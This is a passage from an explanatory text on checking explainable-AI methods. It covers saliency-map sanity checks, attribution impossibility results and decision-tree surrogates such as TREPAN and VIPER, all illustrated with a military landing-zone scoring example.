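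For the landing zone, the Shapley values rank nearness first, clearance second and slope third. The table compares that order with two others.

| Order, most important first | Scores as features are removed | Mean | Scores as features are added | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness, clearance, slope | 40, 30, 20 | 30 | 40, 80, 90 | 70 |
| Nearness, slope, clearance | 40, 30, 20 | 30 | 40, 50, 90 | 60 |
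| Slope, clearance, nearness | 80, 40, 20 | 46.7 | 30, 40, 90 | 53.3 |

The Shapley ranking has a deletion mean of 30, and the reverse order has 46.7. Random rankings would average 36.7, the mean over all six possible orders, and this baseline is needed to judge whether 30 is a good result.

The second row shows a weakness of the deletion test. Removing nearness also removes the 30-point bonus, which leaves slope and clearance worth 10 points each. A heatmap that ranks slope above clearance therefore gets the same deletion mean as the correct one, even though slope never changes the recommendation. The insertion test distinguishes the two heatmaps, with means of 60 and 70.

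Neither test checks the size of the attributions. Occlusion gives clearance 40 points and SHAP gives it 25, but both methods rank the three features in the same order, so they get identical results on each test.

When part of an image is covered with a grey or blurred patch, the patch itself can mislead the classifier, so the score may fall even if the covered part did not matter. The Remove and Retrain test addresses this by retraining the model without the features that the heatmap ranks highest. A headquarters that has only the outputs of a contractor's model cannot retrain it, and the retrained model is no longer the one that made the recommendation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, reports that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

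### Randomising the model

A heatmap that explains a model should change when the model changes. Suppose an engineer scrambles the landing-zone formula so that slope takes over the role of nearness:

Score = 20 + 20G + 10N + 10C + 30GC

The zone still scores 90, but the Shapley values are now 35 for slope, 10 for nearness and 25 for clearance. If a heatmap method still showed nearness as the hottest feature, its colours could not be coming from the formula.

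Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on a large network that classifies photographs and smaller ones that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. In a separate run, they randomised each layer on its own. After each step, they compared the new heatmap with the original using measures of visual similarity and the rank correlation of the pixels, which is 1 when two heatmaps rank the pixels identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

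Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, so the researchers count both methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backward through the network, produced maps that stayed the same however much of the network the researchers destroyed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together, failed in the same way. Grad-CAM's result is not quite clear-cut, because one of the visual measures placed it next to the two failing methods on the photograph network.

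Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. This method adds up the gradient along a path from the reference input to the actual one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two inputs. In one example, the outline of a bird stayed recognisable after the researchers had randomised many layers, because the multiplication copies features of the picture into the heatmap. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once, and the rank correlation that takes signs into account fell to zero. A display would need separate colours for evidence for and against to reveal this change, since showing only the strength of each attribution would hide it.

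In a second test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than chance. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM again changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the label, although the network had never learned to recognise zeros.

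Later studies have qualified these verdicts. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, respond to randomised weights, but that results depend on how the weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these images, which suggests that Guided Backpropagation's original failure depended partly on the test images. Results are more favourable for methods that remove features. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that these methods reliably passed on a tabular wine dataset and three image datasets.

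Researchers have since applied the check to newer kinds of model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both randomisation tests to object detectors, which draw boxes around possible targets. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used weight randomisation on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, and found little similarity between the heatmaps before and after randomisation.

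A method that fails the test is unsuitable for finding faults in a model, but a method that passes can still produce a wrong heatmap. For example, if a programming error swapped the colours for nearness and clearance, the heatmap would still change when the formula changed, so it would pass.

### Repeating with small changes to the input

If a planner moves the landing zone by ten metres and the score stays at 90, she would expect the heatmap to stay much the same. Engineers test this by adding a little noise to the input, keeping only the cases in which the model's output stays the same, and comparing the heatmaps. They exclude the other cases because some small changes should alter the explanation. For example, if moving the zone ten metres puts it within range of the threat, the score falls to 50 and the heatmap should no longer highlight clearance.

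Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, studied how training affects this stability. For a simple one-layer model, they proved that the curvature of the model's output limits how fast a gradient map can change. They trained image networks in three ways: normally, with adversarial training (which adds deliberately disturbed images), and with adversarial training plus a filter that smooths the network's internal activity. They compared the heatmaps on 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly.

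Adversarial training made the heatmaps steadier when the researchers added noise to the image, but less steady by a measure that relates the change in the heatmap to the change in the model's outputs. For gradient maps on a set of clothing images, that measure (lower is better) rose from 11.0 with normal training to 13.1 with adversarial training, and adding smoothing brought it down to 11.8. Smoothing helped in nearly every comparison, but the smoothed networks never quite matched the normally trained ones. Accuracy also fell. On undisturbed images from a set of photographs, it was 96.3% with normal training, 70.8% with adversarial training, and 66.6% with both adversarial training and smoothing. Few commanders would accept such a loss of accuracy in a target recogniser in return for steadier explanations.

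Sixty-five people also judged the smoothed heatmaps to be more sufficient and trustworthy. Those ratings measure trust, and a heatmap can be stable and trusted without being faithful to the model. For example, a heatmap that showed the same colours for every landing zone would pass any stability test. An adversary can also manipulate attributions, which a test with random noise is not designed to detect.

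### Comparing methods

Many practitioners already check one method against another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, by which they meant different top features, a different order, or opposite signs. All but one said the attribution values themselves were not directly comparable, since LIME and SHAP compute different quantities.

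The researchers turned these criteria into six measures of agreement and applied them to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. One of their models was a neural network that predicted a criminal-risk rating from seven features. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. Agreement was worse for a model that sorted news stories by topic, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.

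On images, agreement between methods ranged from strong to almost none. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both used patches of the image as features. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 when they ranked individual pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that feature size may explain the gap, but the two comparisons also used different methods, so they cannot isolate the effect of size.

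Agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because both fit a straight-line formula to altered copies of the input and can share the same errors. The six measures of agreement can miss differences that matter to a decision. Occlusion and SHAP agree perfectly about the landing zone on all six, because they rank the features in the same order and give them the same signs, but only occlusion shows that the zone would fall below the threshold without clearance.

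When explanation methods conflict, practitioners have little to guide them. Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. That would spare users some confusion, but agreement produced by training is no longer independent evidence that either heatmap is right.

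### Changing the reference input

The last check varies the reference input. The table gives the Shapley values for the recommended zone against four reference zones.

| Reference zone | Its score | Slope | Nearness | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three features | 20 | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Gentle slope only | 30 | 0 | 35 | 25 |
| Near the objective only | 40 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Clear of the threat only | 30 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

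Every row correctly accounts for the difference between two scores. In the last row, the reference zone is already clear of the threat, so clearance receives zero and nearness receives the whole bonus. The explanation no longer shows the influence of the threat report, although the decision still depends on it. A commander who took the zero to mean that the threat report does not matter here might not have it checked.

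An engineer can test whether a heatmap depends on its reference input by recomputing it against several reasonable ones. If a feature disappears under one of them, the display should show that. There is rarely one correct reference. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey list all zeros, the average input, samples from the training data, and specially made references such as a blurred copy of the image. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The survey organises older findings more than it adds new ones, since it covers work published up to the end of 2024 and one paper from 2025.

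The choice of reference also affects how useful the attributions are. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) compared two references for integrated gradients: one with every feature at zero (the average, after rescaling) and one with every feature at its minimum. The zero reference was generally worse at predicting how the model would respond to changes, but both were often about as accurate as guessing. The researchers add that nobody can tell in advance which reference is right for a task without detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

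### What the impossibility results prove

The main theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the base value, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

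Suppose a model scores zones only by their distance from the threat, and a zone 10 kilometres away scores 90. The reference is a zone at distance zero, which scores 20. With only one feature, any complete method must give distance all 70 points. Two quite different models fit these facts:

- Model A adds 7 points for every kilometre. A zone at 11 kilometres scores 97.
- Model B adds 10 points per kilometre up to 8 kilometres, then subtracts 5 for each further kilometre. A zone at 11 kilometres scores 85.

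Both models produce the same heatmap, but moving the zone one kilometre farther out raises the score in one and lowers it in the other. The attribution is correct for both models but doesn't help the planner choose which way to move the zone.

The theorem makes this general. A user wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the current input, such as "the score rises with distance" and "the score falls with distance", and sees only the attribution. Sensitivity is how often she detects the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is how often she correctly sticks with the first, each taken for the worst possible model. Then

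Specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. The proof shows that any local behaviour can occur with any attribution value, because changing how the model behaves farther away can give the attribution any desired value while the local behaviour stays fixed.

The theorem applies only if the feature can vary continuously around its current value, some of the reference inputs lie outside the range the user is asking about, and the set of possible models includes simple functions made of straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. The landing-zone table does not meet the first, because its three features are yes-or-no. The theorem covers the worst case, so it proves that the attribution alone offers no guarantee, not that every SHAP heatmap misleads its user.

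Attributions can also perform poorly on average. For one family of very simple curves, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction of a feature's effect for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained 10 neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and computed attributions for 20 cases per network. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were near chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so their results apply less to heatmaps built from larger patches.

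Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism to gradients and counterfactual explanations in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They ask what a user learns from an explanation beyond the prediction. From the prediction alone, she can rule out every model that gives a different prediction. Once she sees the explanation, she can also rule out models that would have a different explanation. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining set of models is less complex than the set left by the prediction alone, as measured by how well its members can fit random noise.

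By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if the function is known to have small gradients and little curvature. The researchers conclude that explanations of complex models at single points provide no tangible information. The definition does not support a conclusion that strong, since an explanation can rule out some models and still leave a set that is just as complex. The result also limits SHAP's usefulness, because a commander whose system is a shallow tree could read the tree instead.

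### Questions narrow enough to answer

Both papers also contain positive results. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. Günther and colleagues show that an explanation can become informative if the developer vouches that it holds throughout a region around the case, or discloses a limit on the model's complexity. A headquarters could write either requirement into a contract. Adebayo and colleagues describe their tests as a step towards stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

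A user with a precise question can also skip the heatmap and run the model repeatedly. Suppose she wants to know whether small changes in one feature affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test using n runs never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

where δ is the range over which she varies the feature, ε is the smallest effect that she cares about, and L is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. With L equal to 1, a range of 5% and an effect of 1%, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. The cost rises steeply when features can act together. For 10 features at once, the researchers estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

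Answering the commander's question about the threat report takes much less computation, since it needs only one run of the model with clearance set to zero. But she has to know to question the threat report, and a heatmap computed against the wrong reference would have left it out.

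## Building and checking a decision-tree surrogate

One run of the model can show whether its recommendation for a single landing zone depends on the threat report, but an officer deciding whether her unit should use the system needs to know what it recommends across every zone it may have to score. A surrogate tree can condense those recommendations into a few yes-or-no questions. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, describes how an engineer trains a decision tree on the model's inputs and outputs, so that the tree learns what the model does rather than what is true. Readers usually assume that features that appear often or near the top of the tree matter most to the model, and that features directly above and below each other may act jointly. Hall cautions that few theoretical guarantees support these readings, so an engineer should always measure how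 closely the tree matches the model.

In engineering, "surrogate" can also mean a fast emulator of a slow simulation, as in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026). Such an emulator may be just as opaque as the simulation. A planning tool could contain one, but it would not explain anything to a commander.

### Growing the tree

The engineer works in five steps:

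1. Collect past inputs or generate new ones, and set some aside for testing.
2. Run the model on every input and record its output as the label.
3. Choose the question that best separates the labels, then repeat the search within each branch.
4. Prune the tree by cutting branches that do not improve its match with the model on cases outside the training set.
5. Run the tree and the model on the cases set aside, and count how often their outputs match. That share is the tree's fidelity.

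Each case is labeled with the system's recommendation, regardless of the true outcome. A zone the system recommended is labeled "recommended" even if it turned out to be dangerous. The cases used to measure fidelity must be different from those used for pruning, or the fidelity figure will be too high.

The third step needs a rule for comparing questions. CART, a standard tree-growing algorithm, commonly uses Gini impurity, which for a yes-or-no label is

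Impurity = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

where p is the share of cases in a group that the model recommends. The impurity is 0 when every case in the group has the same label and 0.5 when the labels are evenly split. The system recommends two of the eight landing zones, so p is 0.25 and the impurity is 0.375. Each possible first question divides the eight zones into two groups of four.

| First question | Impurity of the "yes" group | Impurity of the "no" group | Average | Reduction |
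|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle slope? | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Near the objective? | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Clear of the threat? | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Nearness and clearance tie. Suppose the software takes nearness. The system rejects all four distant zones, so that branch ends. Among the four near zones, the question about the threat separates the labels perfectly, and the tree is complete:

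- Near the objective? If no, do not recommend.
- If yes, clear of the threat? If no, do not recommend. If yes, recommend.

These two questions reproduce all eight decisions. The tree omits slope, despite its 10 points, because slope never changes a decision. A planner can tell from this omission that steep ground does not rule out a zone, and that the system will recommend the steep zone that scores 80.

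Because of the tie, the software could equally have put clearance at the top of the tree. An officer who assumes that the top question matters most would read too much into the order and conclude that nearness matters more than clearance. With real data, a few extra cases in the sample can decide the order. To check how stable a tree is, Hall recommends cross-validation, in which the engineer refits it on different parts of the data. If the top question changes from one fit to the next, its position is weak evidence of its importance.

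A tree can also imitate the score instead of the decision. With the same two questions, it would predict 30 for every distant zone, 45 for near zones under threat and 85 for near zones that are clear, each figure being the average of the scores in that group. Reproducing all eight scores exactly would take seven questions, and slope would return. Hall mentions a compromise, which is to put a short linear formula at the end of each branch. For the landing zones, a single question about nearness is then enough:

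- Distant zones: score = 20 + 10G + 10C
- Near zones: score = 40 + 10G + 40C

The decision tree also depends on the threshold. If the staff raised it from 60 to 85, only the zone with all three features would pass, so slope could decide whether a zone passes. An officer who had learned from the old tree that slope never matters would then be wrong, even though the system's formula had not changed.

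### Querying the model: TREPAN

Each question in a decision tree divides the data, so less evidence is left for choosing later questions. If a tree starts with 1,000 past zones and every question halves the group, only about 16 zones are left for choosing the seventh question. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, solved this problem in the 1990s with an algorithm named TREPAN, which uses the trained network to label new inputs. When TREPAN chooses a question deep in the tree, it generates inputs that satisfy all the earlier answers on that branch and runs the network on them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question.

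To generate a case, TREPAN draws a value for each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data. Like SHAP's independence assumption, this can produce combinations that never occur, such as a zone on a cliff top with a river crossing. Some of the tree's questions may then describe the network's behaviour on zones that no helicopter would use.

TREPAN also chooses where to grow next. It expands the branch with the highest value of

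Priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the branch and fidelity is the tree's current match with the network there. A branch that receives 30% of cases at 95% fidelity has a priority of 0.015. One that receives 10% of cases at 60% fidelity has 0.04, so it goes first. The rule makes good use of a small tree, but rare cases come last. A branch with 1% of cases has a priority of at most 0.01 even if the tree is wrong about every one of them.

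TREPAN can ask more complex questions than an ordinary tree, of the form "do at least m of these n conditions hold?" It starts with the best single condition and tries adding others, comparing the resulting questions by gain ratio, another measure of how well a question separates the labels. Starting from "near the objective", it could add "clear" and express the whole landing-zone rule in one question that requires both conditions. A branch stops growing when it is highly likely that nearly all cases there have the same label. The engineer also sets a limit on the number of questions, which was 15 in the experiments.

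Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets and compared it with C4.5, an algorithm that grows a tree directly from the true labels.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the C4.5 tree | Accuracy of the TREPAN tree | Fidelity of the TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Gene promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
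| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every dataset, though the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. On protein-coding DNA, the C4.5 tree had 155 questions and the TREPAN tree had 10. Those 10 questions contained 36 conditions in total, so counting only questions understates how much a reader has to take in. The researchers used both counts as a proxy for comprehensibility, which is a weaker test than giving the trees to readers.

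### Agents that act in sequence: VIPER

Unlike a landing-zone scorer, a route planner or simulated vehicle makes a series of choices, each of which affects what it faces next. If an engineer trains a tree on the roads that a network-driven convoy used, one wrong turn by the tree puts the convoy on a road the network never chose, for which the tree has no training examples.

DAGGER, an earlier method, deals with this by letting the tree drive. The engineer records the situations that the tree gets into, runs the network to find out what it would have done in each, adds those labels to the data and trains a new tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, kept this loop and added a weighting, and they named the result VIPER. It draws each situation s for training with a probability proportional to

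Weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

V(s) is the total reward expected if the network acts as usual from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the total expected if it first takes action a and then acts as usual. Suppose a convoy's expected reward is 90. On an open road, the worst turn still leaves 85, so the weight is 5. At a bridge, the worst turn leaves 0, so the weight is 90, and the bridge appears in the training data 18 times as often. More of the tree's questions can then go to the states where mistakes lose the most reward. After a set number of rounds, VIPER returns the tree that performed best.

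The weighting allows much smaller trees. For Pong, an Atari video game like table tennis, Bastani and colleagues report the smallest trees that reached a given score, where 21 is perfect and 0 is a draw.

| Score in Pong | Nodes in the VIPER tree | Nodes in the DAGGER tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Each node in a decision tree contains either a question or an answer. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees still do not offer the best trade-off between size and performance. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents acting together, which is closer to a military plan with several units.

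Bastani and colleagues also prove that the share of matching actions can be a very poor guide to performance for agents of this kind. They construct a task in which one simple rule matches the expert's action at every step but one and earns no reward, because the reward depended on the step it missed. Another rule differs from the expert at every step but one and earns almost the full reward. A fidelity figure for a planning agent should therefore be reported alongside a measure of how well the tree performs when it makes the decisions itself.

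VIPER was designed for verification, which means proving mathematically that a controller behaves safely. For a simplified version of Pong, the researchers extracted a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 trial games, then used a logic solver to look for any starting position from which it would lose. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss. The researchers fixed the tree by adding one question at the top, and the solver then proved that it never loses.

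The tree had that flaw, but the original network did not. Bastani and colleagues add that they could not know whether the network had other flaws. A proof about the tree therefore applies to the deployed system only if the headquarters deploys the tree itself, rather than using it as a surrogate for a network that still makes the decisions.

### How deep a readable tree can be

A binary tree with 769 nodes has 385 possible answers, and even a perfectly balanced one would need up to nine questions to reach an answer. For a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree of 9,757 nodes that earned 96% of the network's reward but was too large for anyone to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about VIPER in general. Software can always list the questions that led to an action, but a person cannot work through a deep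 tree unaided.

Listing those questions is still somewhat useful. A display could highlight the nine answers that led to today's recommendation and hide the rest. But the officer deciding whether to adopt the system needs to understand the whole tree, which limits its size far more. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites the finding from psychology that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. A tree with three levels of questions can already contain seven questions.

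Some tasks fit within that limit. Balancing a pole on a moving cart, a standard exercise in control, needed a tree with only one question. The number of features poorly predicts how deep a tree must be, because depth depends on how the model combines the features. The landing-zone system uses three features, and a tree needs two questions to reproduce its decisions. An engineer can plot fidelity against the number of questions and let the officer choose a tree, as long as the officer sees what each smaller tree gets wrong.

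Another way to keep a tree small is to have it approximate the model over a smaller range of inputs. Shi, Zhang and Fan (2019), in *Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees*, think it is hard, if not impossible, for an explanation to be completely faithful to a model over all its inputs. They fit a shallow tree around one image, using the same altered copies and weights as LIME but replacing its straight-line formula. A tree can represent joint effects such as the 30-point bonus. For a photograph that a network labelled "table lamp" with a probability of 0.48, the tree predicted 0.43 and the straight line 0.63. However, they measured the error only at the image being explained, and a tree can match the model closely there while being wrong about similar images.

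### Fidelity overall and by subgroup

Suppose an engineer tests a surrogate of a larger landing-zone system on 1,000 invented cases, and the surrogate's output matches the system's in 950, for an overall fidelity of 95%. She then separates the cases by whether the zone is near buildings.

| Cases | Number | Disagreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near buildings | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| All others | 900 | 10 | 98.9% |
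| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

For zones near buildings, the tree is only a little better than a coin toss at predicting what the system will recommend. The overall fidelity figure doesn't reflect this because such zones are rare in the sample. If the unit moved to a theatre where half the zones were near buildings, and the tree kept the same fidelity in each group, its overall fidelity would drop to about 79% without any change to the tree or the system.

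Small subgroups also need enough test cases. With 100 zones near buildings, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If there had been only 10 such zones and the outputs had matched in six, the true fidelity could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. An engineer who can query the model can reduce this uncertainty by generating several hundred more zones near buildings and running the system to label them, which takes only computing time.

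A tree with no questions can have high fidelity. If the system recommends only 50 of the 1,000 zones, a tree that rejects every zone has 95% fidelity but misses every recommendation the commander sees. The engineer should therefore report fidelity separately for recommended and rejected zones, and compare both figures with this trivial baseline.

Rudin objects to surrogates even when their fidelity is high. If a tree matches the model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a user who doesn't know which tenth cannot trust any of them. This objection is too strong when a commander is viewing a specific recommendation, since software can run both the tree and the model on that case and warn the commander if their outputs differ. The objection is harder to answer for an officer studying the tree before deployment, because she is asking about cases that nobody has run yet.

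### The same output for different reasons

A surrogate can match a model's outputs without matching how the model reaches them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A simple model could then use race to reproduce the scores even though COMPAS never receives it.

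The same thing could happen with a landing-zone system. Suppose every zone clear of the threat in last month's data lay west of a river. A tree that asked "west of the river?" would match the system on all those cases. If the enemy then crossed the river, the system would lower its scores for the western zones, but the tree would keep recommending them. Building the tree only from the system's inputs prevents this mistake, but a contractor may not disclose them. When two of the system's inputs are correlated, it helps that TREPAN draws each one separately, because this produces cases in which they differ and so reveals which one the system uses.

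A tree's faithfulness to the system is also different from its accuracy. Suppose the system is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and the tree matches it in 950. The tree's accuracy can be anywhere from 85%, if the system was right in all 50 decisions where they disagree, to 95%, if the system was wrong in all 50. If the system was right in 45 of the 50, matching its overall rate of 90%, the tree's accuracy is 86%.

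Craven and Shavlik's promoter data show both effects. The network was 90.6% accurate, the tree was 87.6% accurate, and they disagreed on 14.3% of cases. Since the task has only two labels, the tree must have corrected the network on between 5% and 6% of cases and made errors of its own on nearly 9%. The corrections would be welcome if the tree made the decisions, but they are a fault in a surrogate because they hide the network's mistakes from the officer studying the tree.

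### Whether people can check a system from its tree

Even a tree with perfect fidelity helps people check a system only if they can find faults by reading it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested a similar ability at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. They used signal temporal logic, a notation for exact rules about what must happen and when. Engineers often say that people can read such formal specifications. The researchers searched for papers that made this claim between 2012 and 2022 and found 25 on the topic, none of which had tested it on anyone but its own authors.

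The experiment had 62 participants, 13 of whom rated themselves familiar with formal methods. Each saw 30 positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a rule that limited how the blue team could move. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, whether some of those plans would lose, or whether no plan could obey it. The rule appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

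On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would get 33%. The format made no significant difference. Most participants preferred the text. Some found the tree the hardest format, while others found it easier than the formula. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat.

For a commander, the pattern of errors matters more than average accuracy. Participants were right more often than not when a rule was sound, but wrong more often than not when it allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and those familiar with formal methods were highly confident in both.

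A reader could make the same mistake with the landing-zone tree. Its rule, that a zone should be near the objective and clear of the threat, sounds sensible, and a planner who pictures a good zone will find that the tree recommends it. To find the fault, she has to picture a bad zone that the tree also recommends, such as the one on a steep slope. Nothing in the tree prompts her to do so, because it has no test for slope.

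The experiment is an imperfect guide to surrogate trees. Its rules contained 17 to 49 symbols and conditions about timing, so they were harder to read than "near?" and "clear?". The participants were new to the task and risked only a small bonus, while a commander could lose a helicopter. The lack of a significant difference between the formats also does not prove that they work equally well. Their task was easier in one respect, because every format showed the exact rule, whereas readers of a surrogate must also deal with its disagreements with the model. Siu told MIT News that specifications might be interpretable "in some restricted and abstract sense", but not for anything close to practical validation.

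Having people draw examples did not solve the problem in a follow-up from the same laboratory. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) recruited 55 people and had some of them draw example routes before judging a rule. To call a rule sound, they had to draw three winning routes that obeyed it, and to call it unsound, one losing route. One drawing group received automatic feedback on whether its routes obeyed the rule, and the other did not. Accuracy was 67% with feedback, 66% without it and 62% in a control group that drew nothing, but these differences were not significant. The two drawing groups took roughly twice as long as the control group.

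The overall accuracy of 65% is not directly comparable with the 45% in the earlier study, because participants now had two possible answers instead of three, so guessing would have given 50%. The researchers also excluded eight people who had given up. The experiment used no trees, so it is evidence about how hard rules are to check, not about whether trees are a good format. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find borderline cases and show them to the reader. For a landing-zone tree, it could display the steep zone next to the rule that lets it through.

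Few other studies can settle the matter. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search. Only 128 (0.7%) mentioned human evaluation in the title or abstract and had carried it out. The true share is probably higher, since the search missed papers that evaluated with people but didn't use the chosen phrases. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers at leading conferences, one in five of which had evaluated with users. Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Some had only two or three experts, and others asked participants little more than whether an output seemed explainable.

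### Replacing the surrogate with a readable model

Because of all these problems, Rudin recommends that organisations stop using surrogates for important decisions. She argues that a simple model that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, while one that doesn't match leaves users with two models to troubleshoot instead of one. She therefore recommends building a model that people can read and using it to make the decisions.

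The landing-zone tree partly supports her argument. It reproduces every yes-or-no decision, so a headquarters that needed only those decisions could replace the hidden formula with the tree. Doing so would lose the ranking, because the tree treats the zones that score 80 and 90 alike. However, the formula is also readable, and it keeps the ranking.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features in a table. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. A list of three rules using only age and past offences predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS. She also criticises a chart from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, because it shows accuracy falling as models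 become easier to explain but is not based on data.

Craven and Shavlik's results point the other way. On tabular data, their networks were 3 to 13.5 percentage points more accurate than trees grown directly from the data. But the largest gap came from a set of just 303 heart patients, and C4.5 is only one way to build a readable model. Rudin's claim concerns the best simple model an analyst can find after working on the data for some time. Settling the question for a military scoring tool requires trying both kinds of model on its data. A headquarters could require a contractor to do this and report the difference in accuracy. Rudin observes that companies have little reason to volunteer the comparison, since a simple model that anyone can copy is hard to sell.

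Another of Rudin's arguments applies to commanders, who often know things that are not in the database. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. With a readable model, they could see the omission and allow for it. Likewise, a commander who can see that the landing-zone rule has no question about slope or weather knows to judge those herself.

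The case is weaker for images, where a tree of questions about single pixels would be useless to an analyst. Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into them without losing accuracy. Such a network would be easier to understand, but an officer still couldn't check it line by line.

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that an extracted tree performs poorly when it approximates the expert agent badly, so a readable replacement may be a worse planner. One response is to train the tree directly on the task, without a network to imitate. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this. Its training runs usually took at most 2 hours, while training VIPER and the network it learns from took up to 8 hours. The researchers had not optimised either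 program for speed.

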